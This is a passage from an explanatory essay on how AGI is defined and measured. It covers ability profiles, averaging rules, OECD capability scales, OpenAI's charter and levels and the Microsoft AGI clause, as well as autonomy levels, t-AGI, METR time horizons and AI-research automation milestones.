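An overall level shows little of what a system lacks. Two systems could both be Competent AGIs on the grid even if one had almost no memory and the other could barely interpret a picture. Psychologists describe people more fully by testing separate abilities, and two groups of researchers have adapted this approach to AI. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors released in October 2025, scores ten abilities and adds up the scores. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework followed in March 2026, compare a system with a sample of adults on each of ten faculties and do not combine the results.

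### A theory built from test scores

*A Definition of AGI* sets its standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of test results, mainly by factor analysis. This method identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads are usually also good at imagining how paper will fold, but have ordinary vocabularies, the two spatial tests probably draw on an ability that the vocabulary test does not.

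CHC theory arranges abilities in three tiers. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a story, belong to a smaller number of broad ones, such as long-term memory, and general intelligence is at the top. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow the theory in some form.

Hendrycks and his co-authors chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 per cent of the total score, and divided each 10 per cent among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. To earn the adaptation point, a system must discover an unstated rule for sorting cards when the only feedback is whether each attempt was right.

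The paper describes the tasks and gives examples but includes no official exam, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date, but it also means two careful graders could give the same system different scores.

The weights are also a choice, as the paper acknowledges. Planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are each worth one point, although a company that wanted an AI to organise a conference would value planning more.

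It is also unclear what a well-educated adult would score. A score of 100 per cent requires mastering everything on the list, including calculus, which many graduates have forgotten or never learned. Burnell and colleagues cite *A Definition of AGI* among earlier efforts that they say lack robust comparisons with human performance. An AI with full marks would exceed Legg's minimal AGI in some respects, since people can't typically do calculus. It would still be far below full AGI, because none of the ten abilities requires devising a new theory of physics.

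### Half marks for GPT-5

The paper graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is out of ten, so the totals are percentages.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, all of adaptation |
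| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Most tasks with sounds or images |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Inventing facts, some fluency tasks |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
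| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 10 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 scored 29 of its 57 points in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the abilities best covered by the text that models learn from. It scored 28 out of 70, or 40 per cent, on the other seven abilities.

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it does not show how far the systems of 2026 have closed the gaps.

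Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning from experience, which Legg also named as missing. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and the writer Laura Hiscott judge it the only gap that needs a real breakthrough, and expect ordinary research and engineering to deal with the others. They point out that GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent on part of a spatial-reasoning test, compared with 43.8 for the earlier GPT-4o and an average of 88.9 for people. This is good evidence for their forecast about spatial reasoning, but weaker evidence for intuitive physics, where the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a video was physically plausible.

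### Ninety per cent and no memory

*A Definition of AGI* gives the example of a system with perfect marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage, which would score 90 per cent despite having a form of "amnesia". Such a system could solve a hard problem one day and not remember it the next. The paper recommends publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

People can still set a pass mark for the total, as Khoja did in a forecast. He estimated a 50 per cent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote, in a note added to Khoja and Hiscott, that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast. But a model that lost all four points for avoiding invented facts, and no others, would score 96 per cent and pass, even though users could never rely on its answers.

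Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whereas a person's reasoning depends on memory and a machine is often limited by its worst component. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, $p$:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of abilities and $s_i$ is the system's score on ability $i$. When $p$ is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of the product of the scores. When $p$ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As $p$ falls further, the result approaches the system's lowest score.

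Two invented systems show how much the choice matters:

| Rule | Nine scores of 100 and one of 10 | Ten scores of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 91 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 79 | 90 |
| Harmonic mean | 53 | 90 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 90 |

The lopsided system scores slightly higher than the even one under the ordinary average but lower under every other rule. A buyer who needed all ten abilities would surely prefer the even system.

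The lowest score also has a drawback, because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so both would score zero overall, which would hide all the progress between them. Fourati therefore averages the results for every $p$ from −1 to 1. This gives 24 per cent for GPT-5, whose domain scores average 58 per cent, and 7 per cent for GPT-4. His domain scores differ slightly from those in the table.

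He argues that 24 per cent is more realistic partly because GPT-5 scored only about 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning. This is not a good argument, because percentages on different scales don't have to match, and GPT-5 would have scored differently on a harder or easier reasoning test.

Zeros are another difficulty, because any geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the replacement value, even though nobody could measure the difference between such tiny amounts of memory. With the scores in the table above, on a scale where full marks are 1, a millionth gives 15 per cent, a ten-thousandth gives 24 per cent and a trillionth gives 4 per cent.

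His objection to averaging holds despite these problems. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30 per cent. This adds only three points to the ordinary average but raises the geometric mean from 15 to 54. Users would probably notice a change much larger than three points if a real system went from remembering nothing they told it to remembering some of it.

### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

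Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of a total score by not calculating one. They also draw on research beyond test scores, including brain imaging and studies of patients. Eight of their faculties are basic, and the last two in this table combine several others.

| Faculty | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Recognising objects, following speech, understanding text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, actions and internal thoughts |
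| Attention | Ignoring distractions but noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | Forming concepts, learning from rewards or by watching others |
| Memory | Keeping facts, events and skills, and discarding outdated information |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses, switching approach |
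| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular subject |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding suitably |

This list treats general knowledge as only one part of memory, whereas *A Definition of AGI* gives it ten points of its own. Mathematics is not a separate faculty either. A system like GPT-5, with excellent knowledge and mathematics, would therefore have fewer separate strengths on this list. The list omits speed because it depends partly on the hardware and the network, although Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it.

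The proposed procedure has three steps. Testers first give a system many tasks for each faculty, from easy to very hard and in different formats, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions only because of the format. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each of the ten faculties, and these percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

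Burnell and colleagues limit the sample to adults who have at least finished upper secondary school because many real tasks require knowledge that people usually develop through formal education. This standard is lower than mastery of everything on Hendrycks's list, and its meaning is clearer because testers can find such people and measure their performance.

Testers also have to choose how to combine the results of many tasks into one score for a faculty. They could add up the results, or use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions somebody gets right and how difficult each one is. The usual versions assume that anyone who can do the hard questions can probably do the easy ones. AI systems often break this assumption, so testers would need to check that the estimate fitted a system's answers before trusting it.

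Burnell and colleagues illustrate the framework with three hypothetical profiles. A system below the human median in at least one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten should do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything. However, the drawing for this third profile shows a system above the best person in the sample, which is a stronger requirement.

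They had no results for real systems because existing tests left too many gaps, but they said they were working with academics to build private tests. A headline in the newsletter Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) links the framework to a $200,000 hackathon on evaluation.

### Better than the median at everything

Few people are above the median in ten faculties at once, so a person who meets this standard is rarer than "above the median" suggests. Burnell and colleagues don't estimate how few people would meet it. The calculations here are illustrative and do not come from their data.

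If the ten faculties were unrelated, each person would have a one-in-two chance of being above the median in any one of them. The chance of being above it in all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1 per cent).

In reality, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Suppose that scores follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. One way to produce such scores is to draw eleven independent random numbers for each person from the same bell curve, then subtract the eleventh from each of the first ten to get the ten faculty scores. A person is above the median in all ten faculties exactly when the eleventh number is the smallest. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

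| Correlation between any two faculties | People above the median in all ten | People above the 99th percentile in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.8 | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |

Half of all people would pass the median test only if the correlation between the ten faculties were 1, making them a single ability. At a correlation of 0.5, ten out of eleven adults would fail it. Probably nobody in a sample of 1,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten faculties.

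Burnell and colleagues say that a system above every median matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but the people in that half change from one faculty to the next. If scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, a system exactly at the median in all ten faculties would beat about 1 person in 11 on all ten and lose to about 1 in 11 on all ten. The other 9 in 11 would be better than the system at some faculties and worse at others.

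A strict rule may still be sensible for machines, because a company might use one AI system for thousands of different jobs, whereas an employer can give a person with a poor memory a job that suits her. But a standard that a typical adult would meet would have to be lower. At a correlation of 0.5 between faculties, half of adults would fall below about the 14th percentile in their weakest faculty, so a rule that half could pass would require only about the 14th percentile in each.

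### Nine scales from the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) grades AI abilities in levels instead of percentages or percentiles. More than 50 experts worked on its AI Capability Indicators over five years, and it released a trial version in June 2025. The nine scales cover language; social skills; problem solving; creativity; critical thinking and metacognition; memory, knowledge and learning; vision; handling objects; and the intelligence of robots. The experts also drafted a scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the trial version.

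Each of the nine scales has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. To receive a rating, AI must perform reliably at that level and all those below it. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* reports that AI was at level 3 on knowledge, learning and memory, a level that includes summarising information. AI was at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

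The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says that these ratings describe the systems of November 2024. The OECD planned its first update for the start of 2026 and a full version after further consultation. In May 2026, the OECD (2026) published a method for comparing the ratings with what different occupations require. It found that AI was closest to the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from those of jobs that depend on judgement, understanding people and taking responsibility.

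Separate grades on each of the nine scales are well suited to judging which jobs an AI can do. An AI that can't handle physical objects may still be able to do an accounts clerk's work, but an average over the scales would count that weakness against it in every job.

The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. In one way, this would be much harder to reach than Legg's minimal AGI. Two of the scales involve robots, so a system without a body would not qualify even if it could do every cognitive task people typically do.

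The benchmark is also too easy in one respect, because the ratings describe the best that AI as a whole can do, and no single system has to have all the abilities. If nine specialised systems each reached level 5 on a different scale, the table would look the same as if one system had reached level 5 on all nine. The OECD acknowledges that abilities in narrow applications may be hard to combine. It would have to rate individual systems to use the scales as a test of AGI.

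The levels also lack a consistent human standard. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Where no good test exists, the OECD relies on expert opinion. It plans to make the comparisons more consistent. Until then, a 3 for both creativity and vision does not show that AI is equally close to human ability in both.

### Testing machines as if they were people

All three schemes take their categories from research on people, and machines may not have the same ones. Working memory is a single broad ability in CHC theory, but GPT-5 scored full marks for working memory with text, none with sound and one point out of four with images. Testing it only with text would have overstated its working memory.

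The best reply is to test the narrower abilities separately, as both sets of researchers propose. It also helps that Burnell and colleagues describe what a system should be able to do without requiring it to work as a brain does. They accept that some human faculties may turn out to be irrelevant to machines. Testing their ten faculties can still show whether a machine does what people do, even if the faculties are a poor guide to how the machine works.

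Even a narrow test may measure something different in a machine than in a person. Psychologists test reasoning with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete patterns of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures. Most people who take the test can see the shapes clearly, so their mistakes mainly come from reasoning. The models seem to have lost many points because they processed the pictures poorly. Testers can detect this problem by giving the same puzzle in several forms, but they have to suspect it first.

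Machines can also pass a test by using a different ability from the one the test was meant to measure. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a system that stores nothing can appear to remember last week's conversation if its developers paste the whole conversation into its context window. Pasting works for a few long documents but becomes slow and expensive over weeks of work. A web search can also hide a poor memory for facts.

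Whether looking up an answer counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who wants the date of a treaty doesn't care whether the system remembered it or looked it up, but a researcher testing memory does. Burnell and colleagues want to test systems with their built-in tools, but they admit that a system with internet access would be showing its ability to search. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the test still measures search rather than memory.

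Some of the requirements may have little to do with general intelligence. A deaf adult would lose many of the ten points for auditory processing in *A Definition of AGI*, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. GPT-4's zeros for sight and hearing likewise reflected real limitations, such as being unable to interpret a photograph, but they do not prove that its reasoning was worse. Burnell and colleagues say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each additional one probably helps. That seems right, so a low score for perception should sometimes count against a system's usefulness more than against its generality.

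Human tests may also omit the questions that matter most for machines. Psychologists design many tests to reveal differences between people, so they have little reason to ask questions that every adult can answer, but an AI might fail those questions. To address this, *A Definition of AGI* includes questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. Legg's open-ended search for failures would still be a useful addition.

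Machines have some abilities that no human test covers, such as sensing distance with lasers. Leaving these abilities out of tests doesn't matter for minimal AGI, which requires only what people can do. It matters more for superintelligence, and a profile based on percentiles also cannot measure performance beyond that of the best person in the sample. The OECD may eventually extend its scales to abilities that people lack, and Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their list as such abilities appear.

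Nobody knows how well these scores predict what a machine will do at work, and this is the hardest objection to answer at present. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to demonstrate such connections, even where they are reasonable to expect. For example, a system that can't plan might struggle with a long project, and one with poor social cognition might handle an angry customer badly. They advise anyone who wants to use a system for a particular job to test it on that job from beginning to end, whatever its cognitive profile.

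## Stages defined by work done without help

OpenAI, the AI Futures Project and several researchers grade an AI system by how much work it can finish without a person to direct or correct it.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires deciding how to measure "most". Suppose that work on computers takes up 40 per cent of a country's working hours but earns 60 per cent of its wages. A system that outperformed people at all of this work, and could do nothing else, would be an AGI if "most" were measured by wages but not if it were measured by hours.

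In this example, the rest of the hours go to physical work, which may not count. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI probably didn't intend to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, because the definition may cover machines that OpenAI never planned to make. The charter says that OpenAI will also consider its mission fulfilled if it helps others to build AGI.

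The value of work also changes when machines take it over. If AI made translation and bookkeeping almost free, customers would spend their money on other things, mainly work that still needed people. A system could keep taking over jobs for decades without ever doing "most" of the work customers were paying for at the time. Measuring against the jobs and wages of a fixed year, such as 2018, would solve this.

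Some abilities have no clear price. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, though they accept that these may earn money indirectly, through book sales or the success of a good chief executive. Most people can comfort a friend, but hardly anyone is paid to do it, so a machine that couldn't might still meet OpenAI's definition.

### A contract that depended on the definition

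For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

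The charter was too vague to settle such a dispute. Willison quotes a December 2024 report that, under a later agreement from 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

Profits are easier to assess than intelligence, but the two are different. A narrow system that designed very successful drugs might earn $100 billion, but if five companies had equally good AGIs, competition might leave each with very little profit.

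In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. It did not say who would be on the panel or what test they would use. The new terms also made the panel's decision less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. But Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and the two companies' revenue-sharing arrangement would end at verification.

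The companies removed these conditions in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a maximum total. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the AGI clause was gone, and quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". A date is much easier to enforce than a definition of AGI, though the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers.

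The day before that announcement, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of the company's principles. It repeats that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but does not define AGI.

### From chatbots to organizations

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale, which Bloomberg made public two days later. The descriptions in the table come from Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), and the details come from the business news site PYMNTS.

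| Level | Description | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Where OpenAI thought it was in July 2024 |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | As good as a person with a doctorate |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can act for a user for several days |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can develop innovations |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | None |

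None of the levels in OpenAI's scale is called AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was, a fair question because OpenAI's mission is to build it. The charter's definition of AGI probably belongs somewhere between levels 3 and 5. Level 3 is too low because an agent could spend days on a user's errands and still do them worse than a human assistant. A level 5 AI, which could run a whole company, would have to be good at sales, accounting and management, and these cover a large part of economically valuable work.

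The levels measure different things. Level 2 is about the quality of reasoning, level 3 about acting over time, level 4 about the kind of result, and level 5 about the size of the group that the AI could replace. A system might therefore reach them out of order. If a mathematician gives a system a conjecture and it finds a counterexample, it has aided in invention, but it may be unable to spend several days organising the mathematician's trip to a conference.

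Levels 4 and 5 also cover very wide ranges of ability. Level 4 concerns invention, which a microscope can aid, whereas developing an innovation could mean doing all the work from the idea to the finished product. Level 5 concerns the work of an organization, which may be a bakery with three employees or an aircraft manufacturer with a hundred thousand. Doing all the bakery's office work might take less ability than one good engineer has, while doing all the manufacturer's design work would require something close to a superintelligence by any definition that compares machines with groups.

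OpenAI has since set narrower goals. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at an intern's level by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028, according to The Information. In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher it wants to build by 2028 would still work under human supervision.

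These definitions are clearer than "Agents" or "Innovators" because they name a type of work and, for the intern, a length of time. However, a system that completes a long task does not necessarily do it alone. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people at OpenAI still decide what needs doing and hand limited pieces of the work to several agents. OpenAI's figures therefore measure how much work it gives to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

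### Autonomy as a choice

Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers and users choose. They put it on a separate scale from their grid of performance and generality, with six levels that describe how a person and an AI divide the work. The last column of the table lists the abilities they think would make each arrangement likely.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Ability that makes it likely |
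|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | The person is in control, and the AI does routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | They set goals and work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
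| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does smaller tasks | Advancing science with an AI system | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works alone | A fully independent personal assistant | Virtuoso AGI (the level since renamed Exceptional) or ASI |

An ability "unlocks" a level of autonomy, but nobody has to use that level. Morris and colleagues give the example of a car that can drive itself anywhere. People learning to drive or taking a driving test would still need to drive without automation. Others might want to drive for pleasure, or have to take over when bad weather makes the sensors unreliable.

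The last column seems to treat a weak general system as equal to a strong narrow one. Morris and colleagues explain that general systems vary in ability from task to task, so an Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at the task someone consults it about.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates autonomy from ability more completely. It describes an imaginary agent whose model, tools and environment are fixed, and shows how its developers could give it any of five levels of autonomy by changing the user's role. For example, they could make an email assistant ask before it sends each message, or let it send everything and report in the evening, without changing how well it writes emails.

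For organisations that use such agents, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels of permission, from "hands on" to "mind off". However capable an agent is, its level of permission should not be higher than the organisation is willing to be accountable for.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "autonomy" differently, combining it with generality. According to *Defining AI Agents*, their lowest level is a system that can perform a single automated task, and their highest is one that can do all tasks without oversight. A program that ran a city's traffic lights for ten years without human help would therefore rank near the bottom of their scale, because it does only one task.

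Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish the supervision a system gets from the supervision it needs. Only the second reflects the system's ability, and testers can measure it. Suppose a system completes 92 of 100 tasks when a person checks its work as it goes, and 90 when nobody does. It needs very little help, even if its owner always watches it. If it completed only 40 unsupervised, it would depend heavily on its supervisor. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" makes most sense as a description of how little supervision a system needs. Otherwise a law that required human supervision could stop a system from being an AGI.

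### A minute, a day and a month

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed grading AI systems by how much time the human experts they outperform are given. A t-AGI is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. Ngo didn't think the exact standard of expertise would matter much, but he chose experts for the comparison because ordinary people have little experience of most tasks.

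His examples of one-minute tasks include answering questions about a short passage and justifying an opinion. Testers might give twenty editors a minute each to read a paragraph and say whether its conclusion follows. The system would answer the same question and pass if it did better than at least eleven of the editors.

A 1-day AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as reviewing a scientific paper or learning to use new software well. Testers could give twenty economists a working day to review a paper with a mistake hidden in its statistics, and have the system review the same paper. Other economists would then rank all the reviews without knowing which one came from the system.

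Ngo's examples of one-month tasks include writing a large software application and becoming proficient in a new field. A suitable test might be to build a booking system for a hospital that changes its requirements in the third week. The AI would need to remember why it made its earlier decisions and work out which to reverse.

The time limit applies only to the people. A system could spend an hour on the editors' one-minute question and still win. Ngo allows this because he expects that a system that can do a task at all will usually be able to do it quickly and cheaply.

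He thinks long tasks are especially difficult for language models because the further a model gets into a task, the less its situation resembles its training data. Errors also accumulate. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of finishing without error is about 90 per cent for a 10-step task, 37 per cent for a 100-step task and less than 1 per cent for a 500-step task. Being able to notice and repair mistakes would therefore help more on long tasks than on short ones.

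One objection is that an expert may need only a minute for a task because of years of earlier work. A physicist can immediately answer a question about her own unpublished research, while a newcomer might need months to find the answer. Replying to a similar objection, Ngo said it would be unfair to choose questions just because a particular expert had been studying them. The fair test is the research itself, which belongs among the one-month tasks. This is reasonable, but testers then have to count the time spent preparing for a task as well as the time spent answering.

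Two tasks that each take a person a month can also differ in how easily they can be divided. A system can summarise an enormous book chapter by chapter, but inventing a new kind of laser sensor is harder to divide because each week's work depends on what the inventor understood the week before. Ngo agrees that systems won't master all one-month tasks at once, and predicts only that they will master them closer together in time than one might otherwise expect.

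Short tasks are not always easier for machines than long ones. Ngo's one-second tasks include recognising objects and predicting what happens when somebody pushes a string. A system might beat mathematicians given a month on a problem but still misjudge which of two cars in a picture is bigger. Since a t-AGI has to beat people at most tasks, not all of them, it could have this weakness at every value of t.

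In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, and were close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He expected a 1-year AGI to beat individual experts at basically everything, because people can nearly always break longer projects into parts that don't require understanding the whole.

To go further, he added the number of people. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t, and he usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. In a year, eight billion people would put in 40,000 times as much work as the 20,000 experts who have ten years in the contest described earlier. But that doesn't make the standard 40,000 times as hard, because nobody knows how to coordinate eight billion people.

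Multiplying time by people is misleading for smaller groups too. A thousand translators could translate a thousand short books in a few days, a job that would take one translator years. But a thousand physicists with one day each probably couldn't do what one physicist does in a thousand days, because they would have no time to build on one another's ideas.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set of mostly software tasks. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its estimated chance of success is 50 per cent.

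A system with a 12-hour time horizon, as METR measures it, can complete tasks that take people about 12 hours, though it may finish one in an hour. It has to succeed only half the time, on tasks of one broad kind and to a fixed standard. That doesn't make it a 12-hour AGI in Ngo's sense, which requires beating most experts at most kinds of cognitive task.

The success rate makes a large difference. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. A system with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would then have these other horizons:

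| Success rate required | Odds of success | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | About 7 minutes |

The right success rate depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer who can check results automatically may accept a system that succeeds half the time, because she can discard the failures and ask again. A hospital pharmacist who had to check every prescription by hand might save no time. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is more informative for many uses, but people expect a colleague to succeed far more often than 80 per cent of the time.

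The type of task matters just as much. A software task often comes with clear instructions and a test that shows whether the program works. A manager who has to calm two departments and find out what they really want has neither. A long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of ability in management. The result also depends on whom the testers time, because an employee who has maintained a program for years may fix in an hour a problem that takes an equally skilled newcomer all day.

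METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a system can do nearly all the tasks in a set, they can't show where it starts to fail. The estimate then depends on a few of the longest tasks and on the shape of the curve. Suppose only ten tasks take longer than 16 hours and the system completes seven. Its true success rate on tasks like these could be between about 35 and 93 per cent, so the testers couldn't be confident that it was above a half. METR could fix this by adding longer tasks, but it would have to find skilled people willing to spend weeks on each one, or rely on estimates of how long the tasks would take.

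### Replacing an AI company's staff

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses METR's horizons to help estimate when AI will be able to take over the work of AI companies. In the model that it released in December 2025, it defines a series of milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the coding staff of a leading AI project |
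| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research and development, so that the project no longer needs human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher there |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

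The first three milestones concern only the AI industry. The group chose them because an AI that can do AI research may speed up everything after it, which is Good's argument about machines that design machines. An automated coder could still be very bad at teaching children or settling an argument, and it could arrive before minimal AGI.

The fourth milestone is close to the strict reading of full AGI, in which a system matches the best person in every field. The third and fifth are more precise than Legg's "far beyond", but like Chalmers's AI++, they depend on distances between scores and have the same difficulty. If the median professional scores 50 and the best human scores 80, a superintelligence must score 140.

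### Numbers for every gate

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to replace descriptions like OpenAI's with numbers. The scale is modelled on that of the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. Chojecki scores AI systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory and cost-effectiveness, and ranks them from AAI-0 (fixed office automation) to AAI-4 (full AGI).

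To reach AAI-2, a system must improve itself for at least seven days in a row. It must also keep at least 80 per cent of its original ability for seven days while testers change the software around it and nobody repairs the system. An AAI-3 system, or "baby AGI", must find a new type of tool, learn to use it and get better results because of it. Testers check this by removing the tool and seeing whether the improvement disappears. AAI-4 requires at least 0.90 on autonomy, generality and planning, parity with human professionals in every family of tasks, and a price competitive with that of expert teams.

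The test with the new tool is good because it would expose a system that had improved for some other reason. But many of the numbers are less exact than they look. For each axis, the testers choose which raw results count as 0 and 1, so a score of 0.90 may mean different things in two laboratories. They also choose the rate of self-improvement that AAI-3 and AAI-4 require.

Chojecki's measure of autonomy is also flawed, because it gives a higher score to a system that takes more actions to do the same task. He divides the number of actions that a system takes without interruption by a maximum, then averages the results over all the tasks. With a maximum of 50, a system that needs 50 clicks to book a train ticket scores 1, and one that needs 5 scores 0.1. He also recommends reporting the share of tasks that a system completes without human intervention, which would be a better basis for the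 score.

His lowest levels show why autonomy means little without generality. Fixed automation, such as a payroll script, needs an autonomy score of 0.95 on its scripted tasks, whereas an AAI-1 system, which uses a language model to plan and choose tools, needs only 0.5. The script scores higher than the early AI agent because it never has to do anything unexpected.

### Useful work and ordinary ability

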